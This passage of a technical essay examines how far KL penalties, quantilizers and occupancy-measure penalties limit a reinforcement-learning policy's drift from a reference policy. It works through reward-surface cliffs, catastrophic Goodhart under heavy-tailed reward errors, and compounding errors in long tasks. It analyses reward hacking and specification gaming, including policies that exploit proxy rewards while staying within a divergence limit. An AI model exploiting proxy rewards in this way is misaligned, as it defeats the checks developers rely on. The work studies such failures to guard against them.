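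Small steps can also add up. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, 8,000 equal steps typically move the weights only about √8,000, or 89, times as far as one step if their directions are random, but 8,000 times as far if they all point the same way. Direction affects KL divergence even more, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance. Suppose each step produces a divergence of 10⁻⁸ nats. The 8,000 separate divergences sum to only 0.00008 nats, but if the steps all point the same way, the divergence between the first policy and the last is 8,000² × 10⁻⁸, or 0.64 nats.

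Reinforcement learning on language models seems closer to the consistent case. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path during training on problems with checkable answers. They report R², the share of a weight's variation that the line explains. R² was above 0.7 for over 70 percent of the weights, and most values were near 0.8. Training on fixed example answers gave values around 0.4. A weight that wandered at random would average about 0.44, so values near 0.8 are good evidence of steady drift. The pattern held across 13 combinations of model, data and training method.

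The log-probabilities of individual tokens drifted in the same way, with words such as "wait" and "but" becoming steadily more likely. Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to noise in the reward. Whether the final answer is right gives little information about any single token, so the rare patterns cancel out over many updates and the frequent ones remain. Adding noise to training on example answers raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, which supports part of this explanation.

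Accumulation and thresholds can also combine, as in grokking, where a general solution grows for a long time before it dominates the outputs. *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, a forum post, speculates that a misaligned algorithm could build up in the same way while a harmless one still produced nearly all the behavior. Grokking in small networks shows only that such a hidden build-up is possible.

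### Cliffs in reward surfaces

A reward surface shows the total reward a policy earns at each setting of its weights. In *Cliff Diving* (2022), Sullivan, Terry and colleagues plotted these surfaces for 27 standard tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. Reward often changed much faster along the training gradient than in random directions, although the two kinds of plot used different scales. In almost every task, they found occasional cliffs, where reward held steady or rose for a short distance and then fell sharply.

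The researchers tested whether cliffs affect training by taking 12 saved policies facing a cliff and 12 that were not, and training each a little further. At the cliffs, A2C, an older method without clipping, lost an average of 0.3 to 8.5 percent of its reward, depending on the settings. Away from them, it gained reward in seven of the eight settings. PPO's reward changed by no more than 0.4 percent in either group. Some learning rates were deliberately extreme to ensure that the steps reached the edge, so the experiment shows that cliffs can do harm but not how often they do.

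In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D’Oro and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of ordinary single updates on 600 policies for a simulated walking robot. They made 1,000 alternative updates to each policy and ran every result for up to 1,000 time steps. The policies and the simulator were deterministic, so differences in reward came from the weights alone. For some policies, up to roughly 10 percent of the updates cut the reward to less than half its usual level.

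In similar tasks, successful and failing policies produced by updates to the same original policy usually moved almost identically and collected reward at the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. In one task the robot then fell and the episode ended, while in another it got stuck in a position where it earned very little. Policies with the same average reward could also differ greatly in fragility. Small updates often ruined one hopping robot's fast, curved gait, while another's slower, upright gait survived them.

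*Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) gives two reasons for such roughness. Each simulated step feeds into the next, over thousands of steps, and many simulators end an episode as soon as the robot falls, which adds a sudden break in the reward. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) shows that in chaotic systems the surface can be rough at every scale and have no well-defined slope, so there may be no direction for gradient descent to follow.

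Later work has made some policies less fragile. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, changed PPO to discourage actions whose predicted returns had extreme tails. In a walking task, this cut the standard deviation of reward after an update from 799 to 196, but in HalfCheetah, a running task, the same change raised it from 265 to 413.

Language models can also fail abruptly during reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that, within half an hour, went from exploring freely to giving almost the same output every time. Its task was so hard for it that nearly every attempt scored zero, which left training with nothing useful to reinforce. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) also reports sudden collapses, often after a gradual decline in reward that would give developers some warning.

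Nearly all of these failures are losses of competence. A tiny change in a robot's weights can make it fall over, so small steps do not always have small effects. But the robot has not discovered a powerful new strategy, and a random change to the weights is much more likely to ruin a skill than to create one.

### How far smoothness extends

According to *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), the reward surface is smooth when a task has a finite number of states, though it may have many peaks. In control problems with continuous states, the surface is not guaranteed to be smooth. It is smooth for a single pendulum but fractal for a double pendulum, which moves chaotically. Training methods that add randomness to a policy's actions partly smooth a rough surface by averaging over nearby behavior.

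A smooth surface can still be very steep, so the distance over which behavior stays similar matters more in practice than smoothness. To keep the KL divergence below 0.01 nats, the second-order formula allows a step of about 0.0014 along a direction with eigenvalue 10⁴. It allows a step of about 14 along a direction with eigenvalue 10⁻⁴, but there is little reason to trust the formula for a step that long.

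*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found almost spherical peaks around trained policies for simulated movement. When the researchers instead optimized a fixed list of joint forces, the surface became rougher as the movement got longer. One likely reason is that a policy can use the body's current position to correct small errors, while a fixed list cannot. These smooth plots do not rule out cliffs, because they show only a few directions and can easily miss a narrow one.

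The training method also affects how far a policy's weights can move before the policy fails at its task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured this distance by changing the weights at random. Policies trained by evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered copies of a network, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the definition of failure.

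Wang and colleagues tested how far smoothness extends in language models by extrapolating the weights. They took the weights at the start of training and after 300 steps, and extended the straight line between them without further training. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose until about the point corresponding to step 900, then declined as errors in the estimated direction grew. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, the weights still moved in nearly straight lines, but accuracy on those problems fell by roughly 30 percent.

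## What closeness to a reference policy guarantees

A KL penalty acts on the model's output probabilities, so we can calculate its guarantees, and they do not depend on the direction in which the weights change. They limit how likely an outcome can become, but not how harmful it is.

### The policy that the penalty aims for

Training with a KL penalty maximizes

E[r(x)] − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where x is a complete answer, r(x) is its reward, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is

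π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for r(x) and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second term is zero only when π equals π*.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs on new evidence. The reference policy is the prior, the factor exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. The penalty lets the policy keep much of the original model's variety and fluency. Without it, the best policy would give only the answer or answers tied for the highest score, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

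The optimal policy's distance from the reference policy depends on the size of the rewards relative to β. Suppose that an exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the reference policy uses the exploit in one of every million answers. If β is 0.1, the exploit's factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the optimal policy uses the exploit in 2.2 percent of answers. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to about 485 million, and the optimal policy then uses the exploit in 99.8 percent of answers.

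The factor depends only on the reward, so two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. If an honest solution is 100 times as likely as a dishonest one under the reference policy, and both earn full marks, it is also 100 times as likely under the optimal policy. This supports the argument from locality, but only where extreme strategies earn no more reward than ordinary ones.

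It also settles an apparent disagreement about whether the penalty preserves variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the policy cannot collapse onto a few actions, because the optimum gives some probability to every action the reference might take. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards, the optimum itself concentrates on a single high-reward region. Both results can hold, because a probability can be above zero but negligible. If the reference policy finds one correct solution a million times as often as another, the optimum will too, and users will probably never see the rarer one.

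### Impossible and unlikely outcomes

If an outcome has zero probability under the reference policy, it also has zero probability under any policy at a finite KL divergence from the reference. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves this for success on a task, and the same reasoning applies to harm. It also implies that an outcome that is certain under the reference is certain under any such policy.

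The guarantee requires a small KL(π‖π₀), the divergence from the trained policy to the reference. Tang and Munos found that one common way of coding the penalty actually reduces the reverse, KL(π₀‖π), so a developer who uses it does not get the guarantee. Suppose half of a model's answers are ones the reference would never give, and the model otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. KL(π‖π₀) is then infinite, but KL(π₀‖π) is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

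Even with correct code, the guarantee seldom applies to language models, because they normally give every token a nonzero probability. For these models, the useful question is how much KL divergence it takes to make an unlikely outcome likely.

Suppose that an outcome has probability α under the reference policy and η under the trained one. *ThinkSafe* (2026) splits the total divergence into three parts. One comes from the change in how often the outcome happens:

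η × ln(η/α) + (1 − η) × ln((1 − η)/(1 − α)).

The other two terms in the KL come from changes in how the model behaves when the outcome happens and when it does not. Neither term can be negative, so the total KL is at least as large as the expression above. They are equal if training changes only how often the outcome happens. The table gives this minimum in nats for two unlikely outcomes.

| Probability after training | Was one in a million | Was one in a billion |
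|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| One in 100 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| One in 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| One in 2 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Certain | 13.8 | 20.7 |

Raising an outcome's probability from one in a million to 50% takes a KL divergence of 6.2 nats from the reference policy. Raising it to one in a thousand takes only about 0.006 nats, but in a service with ten million conversations a day, that increases daily cases from ten to ten thousand. A KL limit can therefore stop rare behavior from becoming the norm and still let it become much more common.

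The minimum also grows slowly as outcomes become less likely. An outcome a thousand times rarer takes only 6.9 more nats to make certain. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same formula to correct solutions of hard mathematics problems, where developers want a large jump in probability.

A simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, limits the change in any outcome's probability to √(KL/2), so at 0.02 nats no outcome's probability can rise by more than 10 percentage points. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a looser version to limit how much fine-tuning can raise a model's rate of harmful answers. At 2 nats, Pinsker's limit reaches 100 percentage points and rules out nothing, but the two-outcome formula still keeps a one-in-a-million outcome below about 18 percent.

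### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling from the reference policy also produces a new policy whose divergence from the reference we can calculate. Many papers give its KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper limit. If the reference model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true figure never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so unlikely that the n samples almost never contain a repeat, as is usual for long texts.

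Best-of-n sampling limits how much more likely any answer can become, which its KL figure does not show. An answer must be among the n samples to be chosen, so its probability can rise at most n-fold. With n = 1,000, an answer that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference reaches at most one in a thousand. Another policy with the same KL divergence, 5.9 nats, could give that answer almost half the time. Two policies can therefore be equally close to the reference in KL but differ several hundredfold in how often they give the worst answer the reference could have given.

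### From single tokens to whole episodes

All these figures are for total KL, not for the average per token. The chain rule, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states as a lemma, connects the two:

total KL = the sum over all tokens of the expected KL at each token.

The expectation is over texts that the trained policy writes. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is enough to make an outcome certain even if the reference policy would produce it only about once in 10⁴³ attempts. To prevent any one-in-a-million outcome from becoming more likely than not over 10,000 tokens, a developer would have to keep the average below about 0.0006 nats per token.

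A total of 100 nats does not mean that anything strange has happened, since a slight preference for shorter words could account for all of it. But the bound gives no protection at that point, so a developer has to learn about the model's behavior in some other way.

When the total KL between two policies is small, it limits how much the probabilities of real-world outcomes can differ between them, as well as the probabilities of text. By the data-processing inequality, putting two distributions through the same process cannot increase the KL divergence between them. That process can be sorting answers into harmful and harmless, or it can be the world's response to a policy's actions. For example, if two controllers treat the same patient, the patient's body responds to a given dose in the same way whichever controller chose it, so the body's response adds nothing to the divergence. The total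 KL over the episode therefore limits the difference in how often the patient ends up in a coma.

One step in the argument from locality is that nearly the same action probabilities lead to nearly the same distribution of outcomes. This is true if the total divergence over the whole episode is small. For the insulin controller described earlier, the total is nearly 13 nats a day, which is in principle enough to make a one-in-300,000 outcome certain within a day.

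The guarantee covers only the prompts or patients in the measurement. Even among those, an average can hide a large change in a few. Suppose a model matches its reference except on one prompt in 10,000, where it always takes an action that the reference would take one time in a million. The average divergence is about 0.0014 nats per prompt.

Changing a model's settings can change its behavior even when its weights stay the same. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode off and on. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7 to 40.8 percent. If developers measured KL divergence from the reference policy in only one mode, the result would guarantee nothing about the other.

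### When a few answers earn enormous rewards

Designers usually want a high average true reward, and a few very rare events can dominate an average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty protects the true reward from errors in the proxy. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The protection depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows.

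Kwa and colleagues prove that optimizing an imperfect proxy can still raise the average true reward without limit as the penalty weakens. Their result assumes that the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and that the true reward has no upper limit.

If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. When the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so these policies are essentially no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

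The proof builds a policy that behaves like the reference nearly all the time and occasionally picks an answer with an enormous error. Choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of all errors above t to c/t. Each of those errors is worth more than t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1 / the original probability of an error above t).

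With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases.

For example, suppose that under the reference policy the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy can raise the average by at least 10 points by producing errors above 1,000 in one answer out of 100. Errors that large have a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy, so the divergence is 0.15 nats, as in the table. Producing errors above a million in one answer out of 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the policy produces errors above a million in one answer out of 1,000, the average rises by at least 1,000 points and the divergence is about 0.03 nats.

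If the error had a light tail, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, gaining 10 points this way would take about 10 nats, however large the threshold.

A heavy tail makes Z infinite in the formula for the optimal policy. There is then no best policy, because some other policy always does better on the penalized objective. This cannot happen in a language model whose answers have a maximum length, because a finite set of texts has a highest reward. But the result is much the same if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

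The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training would find them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would almost never sample a one-in-a-billion answer, and if it did, a reward of a million points would be easy to spot in the training records. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and possibly the true reward too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, because a model could then make its reward hacks more extreme and stay within the limit by giving up some quality in its other answers.

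### Whether real rewards have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

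Random samples seldom reach the extremes, so the study also included a search for token sequences that the larger model would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best of these sequences in 1 percent of answers would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is also light-tailed.

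Light tails also don't guarantee safety. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured look light-tailed, yet earlier experiments had found that true performance eventually falls as a policy moves away from its reference. They suspect that the assumption of independence doesn't hold. For example, a proxy might score excellent and terrible answers exactly but make large random errors on ordinary ones. Nearly all the answers with extremely high scores would then be ordinary answers with lucky errors, because answers good enough to deserve those scores are much rarer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without this assumption.

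Future rewards may have heavier tails, particularly if they depend on real-world results. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the problem in the theorem, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect of heavy tails by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on scores from a small reward model. They used a stronger reward model to stand in for the true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each training score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which kept the ranking of the answers but greatly exaggerated the extremes. With a KL penalty, the stronger reward model's scores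 rose at first and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising.

Penalties based on Rényi divergence respond more strongly than KL penalties to large changes in probability. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(x)/π₀(x). Rényi divergence of order 2, which is closely related to a χ² penalty, averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, the policy that reaches errors above 1,000 has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy but a Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats. For the policy that reaches errors above a million, the Rényi divergence rises to 18.4 nats, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

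With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's scores rose and then leveled off. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast in a second experiment without altering the rewards. They trained a model to find token sequences that a reward model overrates, and these sequences received extreme scores. These results show that heavy tails can make a KL penalty fail in actual training. They are weaker evidence that Rényi penalties solve the problem. Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence when its order is above 1, and the researchers used the same β throughout, so part of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty. They also used another reward model as the "true" reward.

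### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, a form of soft optimization, directly limits the ratio π(x)/π₀(x). Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an alternative to agents that maximize, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the results. The fraction q sets how selective the quantilizer is. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top 10 percent of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take.

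A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If each action causes some amount of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. It holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of. Taylor also proved that no other strategy that meets this limit for every possible harm has a higher expected utility.

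A quantilizer with q = 0.001 can make an action at most 1,000 times more likely than it is under the base distribution, so it can raise a one-in-a-million action to at most one in a thousand. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is about 6.9 nats, and another policy with the same divergence could take that action 55 percent of the time. The cap also blocks the construction behind catastrophic Goodhart, which makes the rarest answers at least ten million times more likely. Best-of-n has a similar cap, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it limits the growth of the proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as 1/t³.

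The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people cause a disaster in one out of a million attempts at a task, a 0.001-quantilizer may do so in one out of a thousand. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. The gains and losses may nearly cancel in the base distribution, but a quantilizer can multiply the losses without keeping the gains. The base distribution may also be a learned imitation of people, which can behave differently from the people it imitates.

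A quantilizer might hand its task over to a successor that maximizes. MIRI's answer to this worry again depends on the base distribution. If the people whose behavior the distribution describes would almost never hand a task over to a maximizer, the quantilizer will seldom do so either.

Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on hidden costs never being negative. A negative cost is a hidden benefit, something that demonstrators do well but the proxy does not measure. For instance, doctors might reduce insulin before a patient exercises, but a proxy based on cost would give them no credit for the timing, so a quantilizer may drop the habit. The guarantee weakens if hidden benefits have an upper limit and disappears if they do not.

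Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxy rewards, training them to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In a robot task called Hopper, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, while the true reward was for moving forward without falling. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain part of the gap.

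It is easy to imitate a quantilizer when using a model, by drawing many answers and choosing one at random from the best. Training a network to act as a quantilizer is harder, and one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called it an open problem.

Over long tasks, these limits multiply. If an agent uses q = 1/8 once, to choose a plan covering two decisions, the expected harm can rise at most 8-fold. If it uses q = 1/8 separately for each decision, the expected harm can rise 64-fold. An agent that makes 20 choices in a row, each from the better half of its options, can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Each choice adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 13.9, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million sequence certain. Choosing the whole plan at once avoids this, but the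 agent must then judge every step before seeing the results of any.

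## How small changes in action lead to very different states

When each action affects the situations that follow, small departures from a reference policy can add up. Suppose a controller keeps a machine in a safe state, and at each step there is a 0.0001 chance that it takes an action that leads out of that state for good. Training raises this chance to 0.01. At each step in the safe state, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is

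0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats.

In the safe state, the two controllers choose the same action about 99 percent of the time. But after 100 steps, the chance of having left that state is 1 percent with the first controller and 63 percent with the second. After 1,000 steps, it is about 10 percent with the first and nearly 100 percent with the second.

The share of time spent outside the safe state over 100 steps rises from 0.5 percent to 37 percent. The KL divergence between these shares is 1.3 nats, while the average divergence between the two controllers' actions is only 0.023 nats per step. The action divergence totals about 2.3 nats over the episode, so a developer who tracked the total would have some warning.

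Most of the change occurs because the machine cannot return to the safe state. If it returned one step after each departure, it would spend only about 1 percent of its time outside that state under the new controller.

### Copying errors that compound

The classical results on this problem come from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes a copy that picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert encounters. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the copy's total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and may lead to situations missing from the recordings, where the copy can keep making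 mistakes for all the remaining steps. In some problems, the extra penalty does grow this fast.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the copy gets every step wrong after its first error. On average, it makes about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 368 in 1,000. If errors had no lasting effect, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

The bound improves to uTε if the copy's error rate is ε in the situations its own actions lead to, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If a car drifts slightly in its lane, u is small because the expert steers back within a few steps, but if the car goes off a cliff, u is as large as the number of steps left. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, lets the copy act, asks the expert what the copy should have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training data.

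The same reasoning applies to a reference policy and a policy that developers train from it, with ε as the rate at which their choices differ. But longer episodes do not always make copying harder. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies copies trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, and proves that the number of recorded episodes a copy needs can be independent of their length. The result requires that an episode's total reward stays within a fixed range, that the same network acts at every step, and that the network can represent the expert exactly. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between copy and expert did not grow with episode length.

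Ross and colleagues hold the error per step fixed, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of recorded episodes fixed. Longer episodes contain more examples, so in the second case the error per step can fall as episodes get longer. Foster and colleagues' proof limits the difference between whole trajectories, which is similar to limiting the total KL.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that copies of experts in simulated movement tasks got worse as episodes got longer. It suggests the main cause was that the copies could not represent the expert's policy, rather than that they had too little data. Similarly, a policy trained on a proxy reward differs systematically from the reference policy, so more data does not remove the difference.

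Errors can compound much faster in physical control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a copying error can grow as 2^H over H steps, or about a millionfold over 20 steps. Action chunking (predicting k actions at a time) limits the growth to roughly (k + 1)^(H/k), or about 1,300-fold over the same 20 steps if k is 5. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding seems milder when states and actions come from a discrete set, as tokens do.

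### Bounds for long texts and long tasks

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Trainers usually estimate the benefit of an update from texts that the old policy wrote, weighting each token by how much its probability has changed. This estimate doesn't account for how a different early token changes the text that follows. Trust-region theory gives an upper bound on the resulting error. The original bound assumes that later rewards count for less, and it becomes infinite when all steps count equally, as they normally do in language model training. Qi and colleagues therefore derived a version for texts of finite length.

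These limits are very loose for long texts. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers an answer of 4,096 tokens in which the KL divergence at any token is at most 0.0001 nats. The classical bound grows with the square of the length and allows an error of 1,677, although the reward never exceeds 1. The paper's own bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with a second measure of divergence. To bring the 8.2 below 1, the largest divergence at any token and the total over the answer would both have to be about ten times smaller. Training may still go well when the bounds are this high, but they cannot guarantee it.

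Li and colleagues also describe how output probabilities can jump without any deliberate change in the policy. Many large models send each token through only a few of their internal subnetworks. Developers often use one program to generate training texts and another to update the weights, and tiny numerical differences between the programs can change which subnetworks a token goes through. The same token might then have a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. Li and colleagues propose leaving an entire answer out of the update if the divergence at any of its tokens is too large.

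These bounds give more weight to a change at an early token, because more text depends on it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weight is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. In an answer of 4,096 tokens, a change at token 96 counts 400 times as much as the same change at token 4,086. The paper's training method sets stricter limits on early tokens and tightens the limit further once the text so far has drifted. It achieved the best average scores among the methods compared on three years of problems from a mathematics competition, and both parts of the method contributed. This suggests that early changes matter more in practice too, though test scores do not measure how far behavior has moved.

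In the simplest model of an agent carrying out a long task, each step fails independently. With a failure rate of 1 percent per step, the agent would get through 100 steps without an error 37 percent of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, concludes that this is a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. Runs tend either to go well or to go badly off track, which is more like a machine permanently leaving its safe state than like small mistakes steadily building up. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which runs will go off track.

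*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) derives bounds for agents that learn from a teacher's recorded work. It shows when training on only the early part of each recording gives a better guarantee than training on all of it. Its analysis measures copying errors in situations that the teacher reached, not in situations created by the agent's own mistakes.

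### A guarantee based on visited states

Since the harm comes from the states that a policy reaches, Laidlaw and colleagues propose directly penalizing changes in which states it reaches. They define a proxy as a reward that has a correlation r with the true reward in the states that the base policy visits. In other states, the two rewards may differ by any amount. A learned reward model counts as a proxy if it is accurate enough in the states that the base policy visits. If its mean squared error there is at most 20 percent of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.8.

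To compare two occupancy measures, they use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ² = E[μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1],

where μ belongs to the new policy, μ₀ belongs to the base policy, and the average is over what the new policy visits. Their main theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

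The proof first rescales both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. It then splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². If the proxy's average rises by more than that, the rest of the rise must come from the true reward.

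The base policy scores zero on the right-hand side of the theorem, so a policy that maximized the right-hand side would never do worse than the base policy. But it might not do any better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards, but no policy can raise the right-hand side above zero.

The bound's condition is also harder to meet when the proxy is weak. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ². The bound guarantees an improvement if the gain exceeds 44 percent of that maximum when r is 0.9, but 95 percent when r is 0.3. Designers have to guess r because they cannot observe the true reward.

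Choosing χ² over KL matters most for states the base policy rarely visits. Suppose a policy spends 1 percent of its time in a state where the base policy spends 0.001 percent. This state adds about 0.07 to the KL divergence but about 10 to χ², because KL uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies and χ² uses the ratio itself.

### Why a penalty on actions cannot give the same guarantee

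Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing differences in actions cannot guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The result covers every f-divergence, a family of measures that includes KL and χ², and any way of scaling the penalty as the divergence grows. The proof uses an environment with four states, here called A, B, C and D:

- A earns +1 in both the proxy and the true reward, and an agent that starts there stays there.
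- B earns −1 in both, and an agent that starts there also stays.
- C earns +1 in true reward but −1 in the proxy. At each step the agent may slip from C to D.
- D earns −1 in true reward but +1 in the proxy, and the agent can never leave.

The proxy and true rewards are opposites in states C and D, but they correlate overall because of states A and B. In this example, the correlation is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99. The base policy moves from C to D with probability 1 percent per step, and the new policy with probability 2 percent. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.0039 nats in C and zero in the other states. But the share of discounted time in D rises from 12.5 to 16.7 percent, and the share in C falls from 12.5 to 8.3 percent. The proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.083, while the true reward falls from 0 to −0.083.

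Slowing everything down makes the penalty smaller without changing the harm. If the discount factor is 0.9999 and the chances of slipping are 0.01 and 0.02 percent, the divergence in C is about 100 times smaller, but the rewards change by nearly the same amount as before. For any penalty a designer chooses in advance, some environment is slow enough to make it ineffective.

With an occupancy penalty, the new policy does score worse than the base policy. At the discount factor of 0.99, the term √((1 − r²) × χ²) is 0.144, which is more than the proxy gain of 0.083.

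The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment. In a particular environment, a strong enough action penalty can still keep the harm small. The theorem also concerns the KL divergence averaged over time. In this example, the total over an episode, with later steps discounted, stays at about 0.03 nats however slowly the agent slips, so the theorem is compatible with the guarantees that a small total KL divergence provides.

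### Chatbots and agents

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same for a chatbot that answers one prompt. If the whole answer counts as a single action, this holds for every f-divergence. If each token counts as an action, they prove it for KL divergence summed over the tokens. Only one sequence of tokens can produce a given text, so the text so far records every choice the model has made. If two policies choose differently, the states they reach must therefore differ by a corresponding amount.

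When an agent acts in the world, the resulting state doesn't always show which actions it took, because many sequences of actions can lead to the same state and chance also affects what happens. An action penalty on the insulin controller therefore applies to harmless changes in the timing of doses as well as to a steady drift in their size. A penalty strong enough to stop the drift may also block changes that would have improved the treatment.

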